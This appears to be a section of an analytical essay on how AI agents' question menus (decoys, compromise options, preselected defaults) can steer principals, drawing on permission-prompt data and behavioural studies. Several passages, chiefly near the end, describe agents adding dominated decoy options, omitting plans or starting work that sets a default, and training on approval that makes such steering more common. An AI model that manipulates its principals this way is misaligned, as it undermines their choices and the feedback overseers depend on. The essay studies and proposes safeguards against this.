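Codex later became able to ask questions without stopping work. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026), a post on a third-party blog, describes an alpha version from early September. OpenAI's release notes for version 0.153.4, reproduced in NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.153.4*, also mention asynchronous questions.

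In the alpha version, a question appears as a small indicator while the agent keeps working. The user can open it, press a number to submit one of the suggested answers, write something else under "Other", or skip it. A skipped question gets no reply. Each new question shows a countdown, which disappears when the user opens the question.

| Version | Options per question | If the user doesn't answer |
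|---|---|---|
| Claude Code documentation | 2 to 4 | The agent waits |
| Codex, 19 January 2026 | 2 or 3, or free text only | Not specified |
| Codex plan mode, late January 2026 | 2 to 4 | The agent plans around the recommended option |
| Codex 0.154 alpha, September 2026 | Up to 32 | The agent keeps working while the question waits |

Letting the agent continue saves time, but it can create a default nobody chose. Suppose the agent asks whether to use plan A or plan B and meanwhile starts on preparations that only B needs. If the principal reads the question two hours later, choosing A means throwing away two hours of work. B is now the default, and unlike the students with the inherited money, who could switch at no significant cost, the principal has a real reason to keep it.

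### What the model leaves out

An agent may change a menu even when the user tells it exactly what to ask. In *Structured Input Showdown*, a developer gave several coding tools the exact wording of questions and options. Claude Code shortened long descriptions, and Codex often reduced them to keywords.

Shortening the descriptions can turn a reasonable option into a decoy. Suppose the 7-day plan costs $2,000 and B costs $6,000. The 7-day plan is slightly slower and riskier but much cheaper, so B doesn't dominate it, and a firm with little money could sensibly choose it. If the agent shortens each description to the number of days and the chance of no downtime, it leaves out the price. The 7-day plan then looks worse than B on every measure shown, so the agent has created a decoy without inventing an option or meaning to favour B.

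The program that displays the question can also change the menu. The Codex alpha drops options with very long labels and any options after the 32nd. If it drops plan C, for example, plan B is no longer the middle option. The alpha also blocks users from answering when the window is too small to show every option.

None of these limits rules out a decoy. Codex's January tool required mutually exclusive options, but B and the 7-day plan meet that requirement. The plan-mode instructions came closer to ruling out decoys because their requirements for questions included a choice "between meaningful tradeoffs", and a dominated option offers no tradeoff against the option that beats it. A model that has found only two good plans might still add a weaker third to make the list look complete. Researchers could measure how often models do this by checking a large sample of agents' questions for dominated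 options.

### How often users approve

Most of the public data on how people respond to coding agents concerns permission prompts, where the user decides whether the agent may run a particular command or edit a particular file. This data gives some idea of how closely people look at what an agent shows them, but it can't show a decoy or compromise effect because the prompts don't offer a choice between different plans.

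Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. It used these figures to argue for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August.

We can't tell from the 97% approval rate whether users read the prompts. If a careful user would approve 97 of every 100 requests, the observed rate is consistent with careful reading. But if a careful user would approve only 90, then users approved at least seven of every 100 requests that they should have rejected. Anthropic thinks most requests are probably safe and routine, but we can't tell these cases apart without knowing how many are not.

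Users also see only a selected group of prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The rules remove some approvals that users would have given automatically, which lowers the approval rate among the remaining prompts. Bypassing the checks also removes sessions in which people might have approved everything.

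The 39% suggests that users may question an assumption recorded in a plan, although the figure comes from a different product than the Codex instructions described above. It doesn't show that the same users would read a dangerous command carefully, because a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

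Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which requests were dangerous. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Refusals fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% when a tester had already seen at least 50 prompts. We should expect this if people stop reading familiar prompts. But about 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so tiredness after dozens of prompts can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate.

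The fall could also occur because testers who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so the group with 50 or more earlier prompts contains a larger share of people who were never careful. Researchers could reduce this problem by randomly assigning the point at which the dangerous command appears and comparing everyone assigned to each point, including people who stopped early.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for, and they weren't working on their own projects. They had less to lose than a developer whose real files were at risk, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. But a developer at work has no evaluator and may have a deadline. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve a command they should refuse, but weaker evidence of how often they do so elsewhere.

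It also doesn't measure a default effect, because no group saw the prompt with a different answer preselected. To measure one, a researcher would show the same dangerous command with "allow" preselected for some testers, "refuse" for others and nothing for the rest. If approvals were 86% in all three groups, preselection would have made no difference, and something else, such as inattention or trust in the agent, would have to explain the approvals.

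Making the automated check the default was a large change. Anthropic could compare how many new users run Claude Code in this mode among similar groups who joined before and after 14 August, as Madrian and Shea did with new employees. That would show how much the default influences the choice of mode, but not whether users would prefer that mode on reflection.

### Whether an approval is a preference

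Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to write a survey for 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| Reported behaviour | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
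| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data. In the interviews, people said they looked more closely when a request involved changing something or didn't fit the task. But one person decided carefully at first and stopped caring after many similar requests, and another described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver some work.

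The volunteers were reporting their own behaviour. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command. The two groups differ, so we can't subtract one figure from the other, but people may well overestimate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful.

They conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that an agent should not treat it alone as evidence of what the user wants. This matters in practice because developers are building systems that learn from past decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe one project that predicts permission decisions from earlier ones and their context, and another that derives guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback.

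A system like this can mistake its own influence for the principal's preference. Suppose a principal has no strong preference between speed and safety and accepts the agent's recommendation 80% of the time, whichever plan it is. If the agent recommends the same kind of plan in ten decisions, it will record about eight choices of that kind, whether it recommended the safer plan or the faster one. That record will look like good evidence for making the same recommendation again.

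Asking people to set general rules in advance may not avoid the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated review, and some wrote their own rules about which consequences to allow. Those who wrote rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than the other groups. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

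Asking people to confirm earlier might help, because less work then depends on one mistaken answer. In another study that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the finished result. But this also means more prompts, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that each additional prompt may get less attention.

### Software that learns how to steer people

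The figures from coding agents show how people respond to an agent that is presumably trying to help them. A few experiments have studied software designed to work against them.

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained software to steer people by controlling their rewards. They trained a neural network to imitate how people played simple games, then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence this simulated player. They then tested the adversary on real people.

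In one game, people chose between two squares in each of 100 rounds. Before each round, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward, and it tried to steer people towards one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target square more often. People still chose the target square about 70% of the time.

The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It tended to reward the favoured square when the person was about to choose it, and the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so the person often missed the rewards there. Both squares had the same number of rewards available, but the favoured one seemed better from the person's own experience.

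The same method worked in two other games. In one, the adversary arranged a sequence of symbols so that people made more mistakes about when to press a button. In the other, it played the person who receives an investor's money and can return some of it, and it could be trained either to earn more for itself or to even out the two players' earnings.

The menu never changed in the game with the squares, so the result isn't evidence of a decoy, compromise or default effect. But a developer could apply the method to menus by training a similar model on enough records of people's choices, then searching for the third option or preselected answer that most changes the model's choices. Nobody has shown that this would work, and menus may be harder to exploit than rewards because decoys often fail when people have firm preferences.

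Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) studied people who used a chatbot to help them choose a book in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. When the researchers had the chatbot promote particular books, more people chose those books, and people generally didn't notice that it was steering them.

A chatbot can recommend a book, describe it attractively, answer objections and choose which other books to mention. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation as a whole can steer a choice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the alternatives. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to add or remove one book while keeping the descriptions and recommendations the same.

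No published experiment appears to have varied whether a menu written by an AI agent for people contained a decoy, a middle option or a default. The evidence for these effects comes from menus that people wrote, so expecting them from agents' menus is still an inference.

### When the model is also a chooser

An agent has usually made several choices before it asks its principal a question. It may have researched a dozen databases, kept three and decided which one to recommend. If decoys and defaults influence the agent at this stage, they can affect the principal's decision without appearing on the principal's menu.

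Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a decoy effect. Each model played a recruiter choosing among job candidates. The models chose a candidate more often when the list also included a decoy, someone inferior to that candidate. Some changes to irrelevant details of the decoy, such as gender, strengthened the effect. The effect persisted when the researchers warned the models about it and when they changed the description of the recruiter's role.

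Both models are now several generations old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. It is still useful to know that the warning failed, because most developers would first try telling a model to ignore decoys.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested how defaults, suggestions and highlighted information affected language models' choices, using a task that Callaway and colleagues had designed for people. The chooser sees a table of options, can pay to reveal hidden values, and then picks one option. The models were much more susceptible to these nudges than people were. Some models paid to reveal far too much information, while others chose without revealing any.

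Asking the models to reason step by step changed what they chose, and showing them examples of human choices made them behave more like people. Neither method removed their sensitivity to nudges. The study covered only a few models and one kind of task, but the web pages an agent reads when comparing products often contain defaults and highlighted options.

Suppose an agent is choosing three database services to show the principal. It includes a service called X in half of its shortlists. The company that sells X then adds an inferior package to its website, and X now appears in 70% of shortlists. If principals choose X 40% of the time when it is on the menu, its final share rises from

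0.5 × 40% = 20% to 0.7 × 40% = 28%.

The principal never sees the inferior package. They may compare the three services perfectly and still be more likely to end up with X, because they can't choose a service the agent left out.

A smaller bias can affect which option the agent recommends. Suppose a principal chooses B 55% of the time when the agent recommends B and 30% of the time when it recommends A. If the agent recommends each equally often, B's share is 42.5%. If a decoy makes the agent recommend B 60% of the time, B's share is

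0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 30% = 45%.

A 10-point change in the agent's recommendations has led to a 2.5-point change in the principal's choices, because the principal often disagrees. But if the principal doesn't answer and the recommended option takes effect, the outcome changes by the full 10 points.

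## Rules for choosing the alternatives and the preselected answer

An agent that asks about the database migration must decide which plans to list and whether to preselect one. The experiments show how these decisions can change the answer, but they are weaker evidence of what a well-meaning agent should do. Most of the rules therefore rest on argument and arithmetic, and researchers have tested only parts of them.

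### Which plans belong on the menu

The agent can start by working out which principals each plan would suit. Suppose that only delay and downtime matter, and let r be the number of days of delay that would hurt the firm as much as downtime would. Each plan's expected harm, measured in days of delay, is then its length in days plus r times its chance of downtime.

| Plan | Expected cost, in days of delay | When it is the cheapest |
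|---|---|---|
| A: 2 days, 90% | 2 + 0.10r | r below 44 |
| B: 6 days, 99% | 6 + 0.01r | r between 44 and 667 |
| C: 12 days, 99.9% | 12 + 0.001r | r above 667 |
| 7 days, 97% | 7 + 0.03r | never |

A and B are equally good when a 9-point cut in the risk is worth 4 extra days, so r = 4/0.09, or about 44. For B and C, r is 6/0.009, or about 667. The 7-day plan is always worse than B.

This suggests listing every plan that is best for some plausible value of the principal's r. If the agent knows that r is between 10 and 200, it should list A and B. If the principal runs a hospital and r could be 1,000, the agent should also list C. The 7-day plan is not best for any value of r, so it is never listed. The rule therefore removes decoys without the agent having to look for them.

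The agent has to count everything that matters before it drops a plan. Suppose the 7-day plan costs $2,000, the others cost $6,000 each, and each day of delay costs $1,000. With prices included, the 7-day plan has the lowest total cost for any r between about 14 and 150. In that range, it would be a mistake to drop the plan because B is faster and safer.

The agent can provide better evidence about whether B is good by explaining how it estimated the risks of A and B, and how sure it is, than by keeping the decoy. The decoy can still be informative. As Howes and colleagues argued, if the agent found the 7-day plan independently, the fact that B beats it is some evidence that B is good.

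Plan C is harder to decide about, because listing it could help some principals and mislead others. The agent should compare the average gain with the average loss, without counting its own preference for B. Suppose that 10% of principals would be $5,000 better off with C and would choose it if they saw it. Listing C then gains an average of $500 per principal. If listing it also leads another 10% to take B as the middle option when A would have suited them better, and each loses $1,000, the average loss is $100, so the agent should list C. If only 1% would benefit from C, the average gain would be $50, and the agent should leave it out.

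An agent also has good reason to drop only plans that no sensible principal would want, and to keep those that it expects some principals to choose by mistake. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) shows how much an agent would need to know before dropping the second kind. Suppose that plan A would work for 60% of firms and plan B for 50%. The two groups might overlap by only 10%, so that every firm has at least one plan that works. If the agent offers both plans and every firm picks one that works for it, all of them succeed. If every firm outside the overlap picks the plan that fails, only 10% succeed. Imposing A would make 60% succeed, so the agent can't tell from the success rates alone whether that would be better than offering a choice.

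### Omitted plans and answers outside the list

Agents that never mention the alternatives can make choices their users would not have made. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded four blind or low-vision people using a web agent for a week. In 13% of the tasks the agent could carry out, several options, such as equally cheap hotels, fitted the request, and the agent picked one without asking.

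The researchers then built an agent that pauses at such points and shows the alternatives. In a study of ten blind or low-vision people, participants' choices matched their preferences more closely with this agent than with OpenAI's Operator or a fully automated agent. The study was small and compared asking with not asking, so it doesn't show which alternatives an agent should list.

If the agent leaves a plan out, it should say so and give the reason: "I left out a 12-day plan because it would miss your deadline." The principal can then correct a wrong assumption about the deadline. But even mentioning the plan could affect the choice. In Simonson's battery experiment, an option that students could see but not choose still made its neighbour more popular, by 9 percentage points in one case. If the agent describes C in detail and then says it is unavailable, B may still look like a compromise.

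The agent could instead put the details behind a link, or report the omitted plans after the principal answers and offer a chance to change the answer. Reporting them afterwards keeps C from influencing the first answer, but a busy principal may never read the report. Nobody seems to have compared these designs on menus written by agents.

The agent should also accept an answer outside the list, as current question tools do. If the principal has no other plan in mind, the agent could ask how many days of delay would be as bad as an outage, which gives r. An answer of 10 favors A, and an answer of 300 favors B. If the answer is close to 44, the agent can say that the two plans are about equally good.

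This approach uses the principal's knowledge of the business and the agent's knowledge of the databases. It also avoids most menu effects, because there is no list of plans to compare. But people may struggle to give a figure, and any example the agent mentions could influence their answer, as the previous commissioner's allocation influenced the students dividing up scarce water.

### No menu is neutral

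The obvious objection to all these rules is that every menu influences people, so it may seem pointless to forbid some of them. The menu affects the choice whether or not B is the middle option, and whether C is included or left out.

But an agent can still choose the menu without regard to which answer it wants. One test is whether it would have written the same menu if it had favoured A. The rule based on r passes this test because the range of plausible values doesn't depend on the agent's preference. Adding the 7-day plan to make B look good fails it, because an agent that favoured A would have added a decoy for A instead.

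This test is hard to run on a shopkeeper, but researchers can run the same agent twice, changing only which plan it has reason to favour, and compare the menus. A developer could also have one copy of the model write the menu before another copy decides what to recommend. Both ideas are proposals, and matching menus would show only that the agent's preference did not affect the menu.

It would not show that the list has no effect. If r might be above 667, the agent has to include C, and some principals may then choose B because it is in the middle. The agent has done nothing wrong by including C, but it should be careful about treating a choice of B as evidence of what the principal wants.

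### Requiring an answer

Once the agent has its list, it can present the plans with none preselected and wait for the user to choose. Active choice of this kind has had one large, unplanned real-world trial. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied an American financial company that gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. In November 1997 the company replaced the form with a telephone number that people could call if they wanted to join.

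After three months, 69% of the employees who had to return the form were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who had to call. The gap was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. As with automatic enrolment, much of the early effect came from people who would have joined later anyway.

The deadline doesn't seem to have led to careless choices. On average, employees with the form chose contribution rates similar to those that employees with the telephone number had reached after 30 months. Their rates also didn't vary more, after adjusting for pay, age, sex and marital status.

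Two things limit what we can learn from this. The company switched from paper to telephone at the same time, so the researchers could not separate the effect of requiring an answer from that of the paper form. The company also added at least 50 cents for every dollar employees contributed, up to a limit, so most people had a good reason to join. In the British savings app, active choice made almost no lasting difference. Having to answer may mainly speed up decisions people already want to make.

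Reminders look even weaker. At another company, Carroll and colleagues studied employees who had not joined the plan and had received a survey about it. Of the 123 who replied, 3.3% joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7% of those who did not reply. Those who replied were not a random group, but answering questions about the plan clearly didn't prompt many of them to join.

### When waiting costs more than answering

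Carroll and colleagues also built a model of when active choice is better than a default. A person starts with an unsuitable default, which costs them an amount L in every period that they keep it. Changing it takes effort, and the cost of this effort, c, varies because some days are busier than others. The person acts once the cost falls below a cutoff, c*. If p is the chance of this happening in any one period, the expected total loss is

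E(c | c < c*) + L × (1 − p)/p.

The first term is the average cost of acting on a day when the person is willing to act. The second is the daily loss multiplied by the expected number of days the person waits.

Suppose that the effort of changing an unsuitable default costs between $10 and $50 on any given day, with every amount equally likely, and that keeping the default costs $5 a day. A patient person does best to act when the effort costs less than $30, which happens on half of all days. On average they wait one day and spend $20 on the change, for a total of $25. Forcing them to act immediately would cost them $30 on average, so they are better off with the default.

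Someone who gives future costs much less weight might act only when the cost is below $15, which happens on one day in eight. On average, they spend $12.50 on the change but wait seven days, which costs another $35, for a total of $47.50. Forcing this person to act immediately saves them an average of $17.50.

The loss from a default also depends on how far it is from what each person needs. If everyone needs nearly the same thing, a default in the middle does little harm. Active choice is best when people procrastinate a lot and their needs differ. In the model, the best default is sometimes at one end of the range, where it suits people near that end and is bad enough for the others to make them choose something else.

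The model assumes that people know what is best for them. Carroll and colleagues thought this reasonable for how much to save but not for which funds to buy, a subject many employees know little about, so they recommended a good default for the funds. In the migration, likewise, the AI can reasonably require the principal to say how much harm an outage would do, but it shouldn't require the principal to choose a method for copying the records.

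Requiring people to choose is also open to objection. *Nudging to donate organs* argues that making everyone decide about donation respects their judgement better than either default, but accepts that this is coercive. An agent that stops work until someone answers puts much milder pressure on its principal. That pressure is probably justified for a choice between A and B, but not for naming a temporary file.

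### How many answers follow the default

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) describes a way to measure how much defaults affect choices. Suppose an agent handles many similar migrations and randomly preselects plan A or plan B. Suppose also that principals choose B 64% of the time when B is preselected and 24% of the time when A is.

So 24% choose B even when the agent has ticked A, and 36% choose A even when it has ticked B. The other 40% take whichever plan the agent ticked. Of the 60% whose answer doesn't depend on the tick, 40% (24/60) favour B.

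These figures are valid only if the agent chooses which plan to tick at random, so that both groups of principals are alike. The tick also must not change which plan is better, which rules out cases where the agent has already started on B. People who choose the same plan either way must prefer it, and nobody may react against the tick. If 5% of principals always chose the unticked plan out of suspicion, 45% would have to be following the tick to produce the same 40-point difference.

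To conclude that 40% of all principals prefer B, we also have to assume that those who follow the default have the same preferences as the rest. They might not, because they may be in a hurry, and people in a hurry may prefer the faster plan. Without this assumption, the share who prefer B could be anywhere from 24% (if none of the followers prefer it) to 64% (if all of them do).

A third group with nothing ticked would provide a check. If 52% of that group chose B, then 28 of the 40 followers in every 100 principals, or 70%, must have chosen it. That would suggest followers differ from everyone else, as long as people choose well when the agent ticks nothing.

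The method needs many decisions. With 200 decisions in each group, the estimate that 40% follow the default has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. An agent that tried this on one principal, with ten decisions of each kind, would have a margin of about 40 points and learn almost nothing. Ticking a plan at random also means that some people who follow the default will get the worse plan. The agent should do it only when it has no good reason to favour either plan and the principal can easily change the answer later.

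### Which plan to preselect

In a hypothetical group of 100 principals who fit all these assumptions, 40 choose whichever plan the agent ticks, and 60 choose the plan they prefer whatever the agent does. In both the whole group and the 40 who follow the tick, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B.

| What the agent does | Principals who get the plan they like less |
|---|---|
| Preselects A for everyone | 16 |
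| Preselects B for everyone | 24 |
| Preselects its prediction for each principal, right 80% of the time | 8 |
| Preselects nothing, and the 40 choose at random | 20 |
| Preselects nothing, and the 40 choose what they prefer | 0 |

A default based on a good prediction of what each principal wants is better than one default for everyone. It is also better than active choice if more than a fifth of the principals who follow the tick would choose wrongly without it. But the agent can easily overestimate its accuracy, because principals who follow the tick will appear to confirm the prediction.

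An agent that can't predict individual preferences might choose the default that the fewest people reject. Here that is A, since 24% opt out of A and 36% opt out of B. This rule, called opt-out minimisation, needs very little information. It can be wrong, for example when people who procrastinate do better with a default bad enough to make them opt out.

These cases may not matter much in practice. In 2015 Douglas Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov concluded from simulations that minimising opt-outs does little harm even when it isn't the best policy. In *Optimal Default Options*, Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell showed that minimising opt-outs is approximately optimal under much weaker conditions than earlier work had required.

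The best policy can also depend on how much effort switching really takes. In retirement data, Goldin and Reck found that employees behave as if leaving a default costs them about $2,000. If less than about $120 to $180 of this is a real burden and the rest is a mistake, the best policy is to promote active choice. Otherwise, it is to set the default that the fewest employees would opt out of. Few people would value the trouble of filling in a form at $2,000, but $150 is harder to rule out.

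Opt-out counts also don't measure how much each mistake costs. Suppose a firm that needs B loses $10,000 if it gets A, while a firm that prefers A loses only $1,000 if it gets B. Preselecting A costs the 100 principals 16 × $10,000 = $160,000, and preselecting B costs them 24 × $1,000 = $24,000. The agent should preselect B even though more principals reject it.

The most reversible option is a better guide to what the agent should do if nobody answers. In the migration, this may be a step that plans A and B both require, such as copying the records to the new database while the old one stays in use. Suppose copying first costs $500 in delay, and undoing B would cost $5,000 if it were the wrong choice. If the agent is 80% sure of B, starting it has an expected cost of 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000, so copying the records is better. Starting B is better if the agent is more than 90% sure.

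This rule depends on whether the principal can undo the consequences. An employee who has not joined a retirement plan can join at any time, but can't recover the employer's contributions from the years they missed. A default that only postpones the decision can therefore be expensive too.

### Defaults that a computer works out

An agent can also calculate a default from what it knows about the options. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) studied how to design such interventions, and they tested several in later experiments. They assume that people have limited attention, so a good menu saves them from looking up information that would not change their choice.

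Cherep and colleagues, who adapted these experiments for language models, describe one in which people chose among baskets of prizes. They could see how many points each kind of prize was worth, but had to spend 2 points to reveal how many prizes of a given kind a basket held. In half of the games, they could accept a default, the basket with the most prizes in total.

People earned about 161 points without the default and 175 with it. Choosing at random earns 150, and playing optimally earns about 184. The default therefore raised people's gain over random choice from about a third of the possible gain to about three-quarters, which is good evidence that a simple calculation can produce a helpful default.

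The calculation left out how much each prize was worth in that game, so it worked best when the prizes had similar values. An agent in the migration has a similar problem, because it doesn't know r. If it thinks r is equally likely to be 10, 50 or 200, A is on average as bad as 10.7 days of delay and B as bad as 6.9, so it should preselect B. A principal whose r is 10 would still do better with A, at 3 days against 6.1.

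In the game, the researchers knew exactly what was in every basket. In the migration, an agent could misjudge the risk of B and so calculate a bad default. Four of the language models that Cherep and colleagues tested had the same average score with the default, 179.5 points, which suggests that they accepted it every time. They did better than people in this game, but always accepting the default would hurt them if it were bad.

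In another experiment, researchers helped people choose without preselecting an option. They revealed six numbers for free, three of them chosen using a model of human attention. Cherep and colleagues found that the same approach also improved some language models' choices. An agent could likewise put the most useful facts first, such as each plan's length and chance of downtime, and leave the rest for later.

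### Telling the principal about the default

Warning people about a default does not necessarily stop it from influencing them. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with hypothetical advance directives, in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The default influenced both the people who learned about it before they chose and those who learned about it afterwards and could then change their answers.

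Defaults can influence people without deceiving them, so a developer can't rely on a notice to remove that influence. People who know about a default can still take it as advice or accept it to save effort.

The agent should therefore explain why it ticked B: "I preselected B because you said last month that an outage would be very costly." Unlike a bare notice that B is preselected, this gives the principal a reason they can check. But a reason may also make the default more persuasive. *Beyond Standard Defaults* proposes that defaults with a stated reason promote green purchases by reducing people's resistance to being steered. The agent should still disclose its reason for the sake of honesty, but it also needs to choose the default carefully.

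### Learning preferences from answers

An agent that remembers its principal's answers can use them next time, and a developer can use the answers of many principals to train a new model. If the menu influenced those answers, both the agent and the new model can learn the wrong preferences.

Suppose that 60% choose A and 40% choose B when these are the only plans. A system that relies on Luce's rule, and so expects the ratio of these shares to stay constant, can measure the preference for B by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of B's share divided by A's:

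ln(40/60) = −0.41.

The negative number means that people prefer A. Suppose the menu also includes the 7-day plan, and the shares become 45% for A, 52% for B and 3% for the decoy. The log-odds are then ln(52/45) = +0.14, so the system infers that people prefer B, even though nothing about A, B or the firms has changed. The 12-point gain for B is hypothetical but close to what the best decoys achieved in 1982. Many later experiments found smaller effects or none.

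A default can cause the same mistake with only two plans. With the earlier figures, a system that has data only from menus with B preselected estimates the log-odds for B as ln(64/36) = +0.58. If it also has data from menus with A preselected and can tell the two kinds apart, averaging the two log-odds gives −0.29, or a 43% preference for B. This is slightly above the earlier estimate of 40% because averaging assumes that the default shifts everyone's log-odds equally, instead of dividing people into those who follow it and those who don't.

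Language models learn from choices in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods assume the ratio between two responses' choice shares stays the same whatever other responses are offered, and shows how this assumption can reverse a preference.

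Their example uses near-duplicates instead of decoys. Suppose that 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another. If the menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The answer of the less popular kind gets the highest score, because the two answers of the popular kind split their support like the red and blue buses.

Xu and colleagues then tested this on real text. They used GPT-4 to simulate people who preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A scoring model trained on pairs of answers predicted the preferred one about 70% of the time. When each menu had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the model's accuracy fell below 50%. We should expect this because the three GPT-4 answers split about 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

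The models are now several generations old, and the experiment used one question and no human choosers. But the problem comes from the mathematics, so better models alone won't remove it. Training on pairs avoided the problem in this experiment. It returns if developers train on choices from menus of three or four plans, such as agents now write, without accounting for the other options on the menu.

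Wu (2026) writes in *Aligning to Illusions* that later research on faulty feedback has mostly treated it as random noise. Menu effects instead push many answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers from the same menus only makes the system more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Why asking again may not reveal the mistake

Asking the principal to explain or confirm the choice may not catch such errors. In Wu's experiment, fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected.

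This result doesn't show that people lack preferences or that a menu can change them. The swap came after the choice, the text was unfamiliar and the stakes were low. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, though they rarely objected at the time. Someone choosing a plan for their own company would probably notice a swap more often. Still, an agent should not take "yes, B is right" as strong evidence that B was the principal's own idea.

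Wu also tested the effect of training on wrong answers. Reversing 10% of the answers at random lowered a small scoring model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so an ordinary check would probably miss the errors. When Wu reversed 30% of the answers, the model reversed 40% of its own judgements if the affected pairs were those with the least clear preferences, compared with 23% if they were the clearest pairs. Decoys mostly affect undecided people, so the errors they cause may also fall on the unclear pairs. This is an inference, because Wu did not test menus.

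### When approval is the reward

Training could also change the menus an agent offers. Suppose a developer gives the agent one point whenever a principal accepts its recommendation. When the agent recommends A from a menu of only A and B, 60% accept. When it adds a decoy for A, 72% accept. Adding the decoy earns the agent an average of 0.12 more points per recommendation.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. In the standard version that Xu and colleagues describe, the final probability of an output is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), where a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. Suppose that the agent originally added a decoy to 10% of its menus, so the odds were 1 to 9, and that β is 0.05. After training, the odds are

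(1/9) × e^(0.12/0.05) = 1.22,

and 55% of its menus have a decoy. The agent doesn't need to know what a decoy is or want to manipulate anyone. Training makes menus more common if people accept the recommendation more often, whatever the reason.

In this example, the reward favours A, the plan that most people already prefer. This harms the 12 in every 100 principals who would have chosen B from the shorter menu. An agent trained this way could have a very high approval rate and still serve the minority worse than before.

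The formula is standard, but here it only shows what could happen. Nobody appears to have shown that training for approval produces decoys in real agents, and it may not if most principals have firm preferences. Researchers could test this by counting the dominated options in an agent's menus before and after such training.

A developer can also reduce the incentive by rewarding the agent for meeting the deadline and avoiding downtime instead of for getting approval. These two goals could be weighted by how much the principal said each mattered before seeing any plans. Adding the 7-day plan to the menu would then earn the agent nothing unless it led to a better migration.
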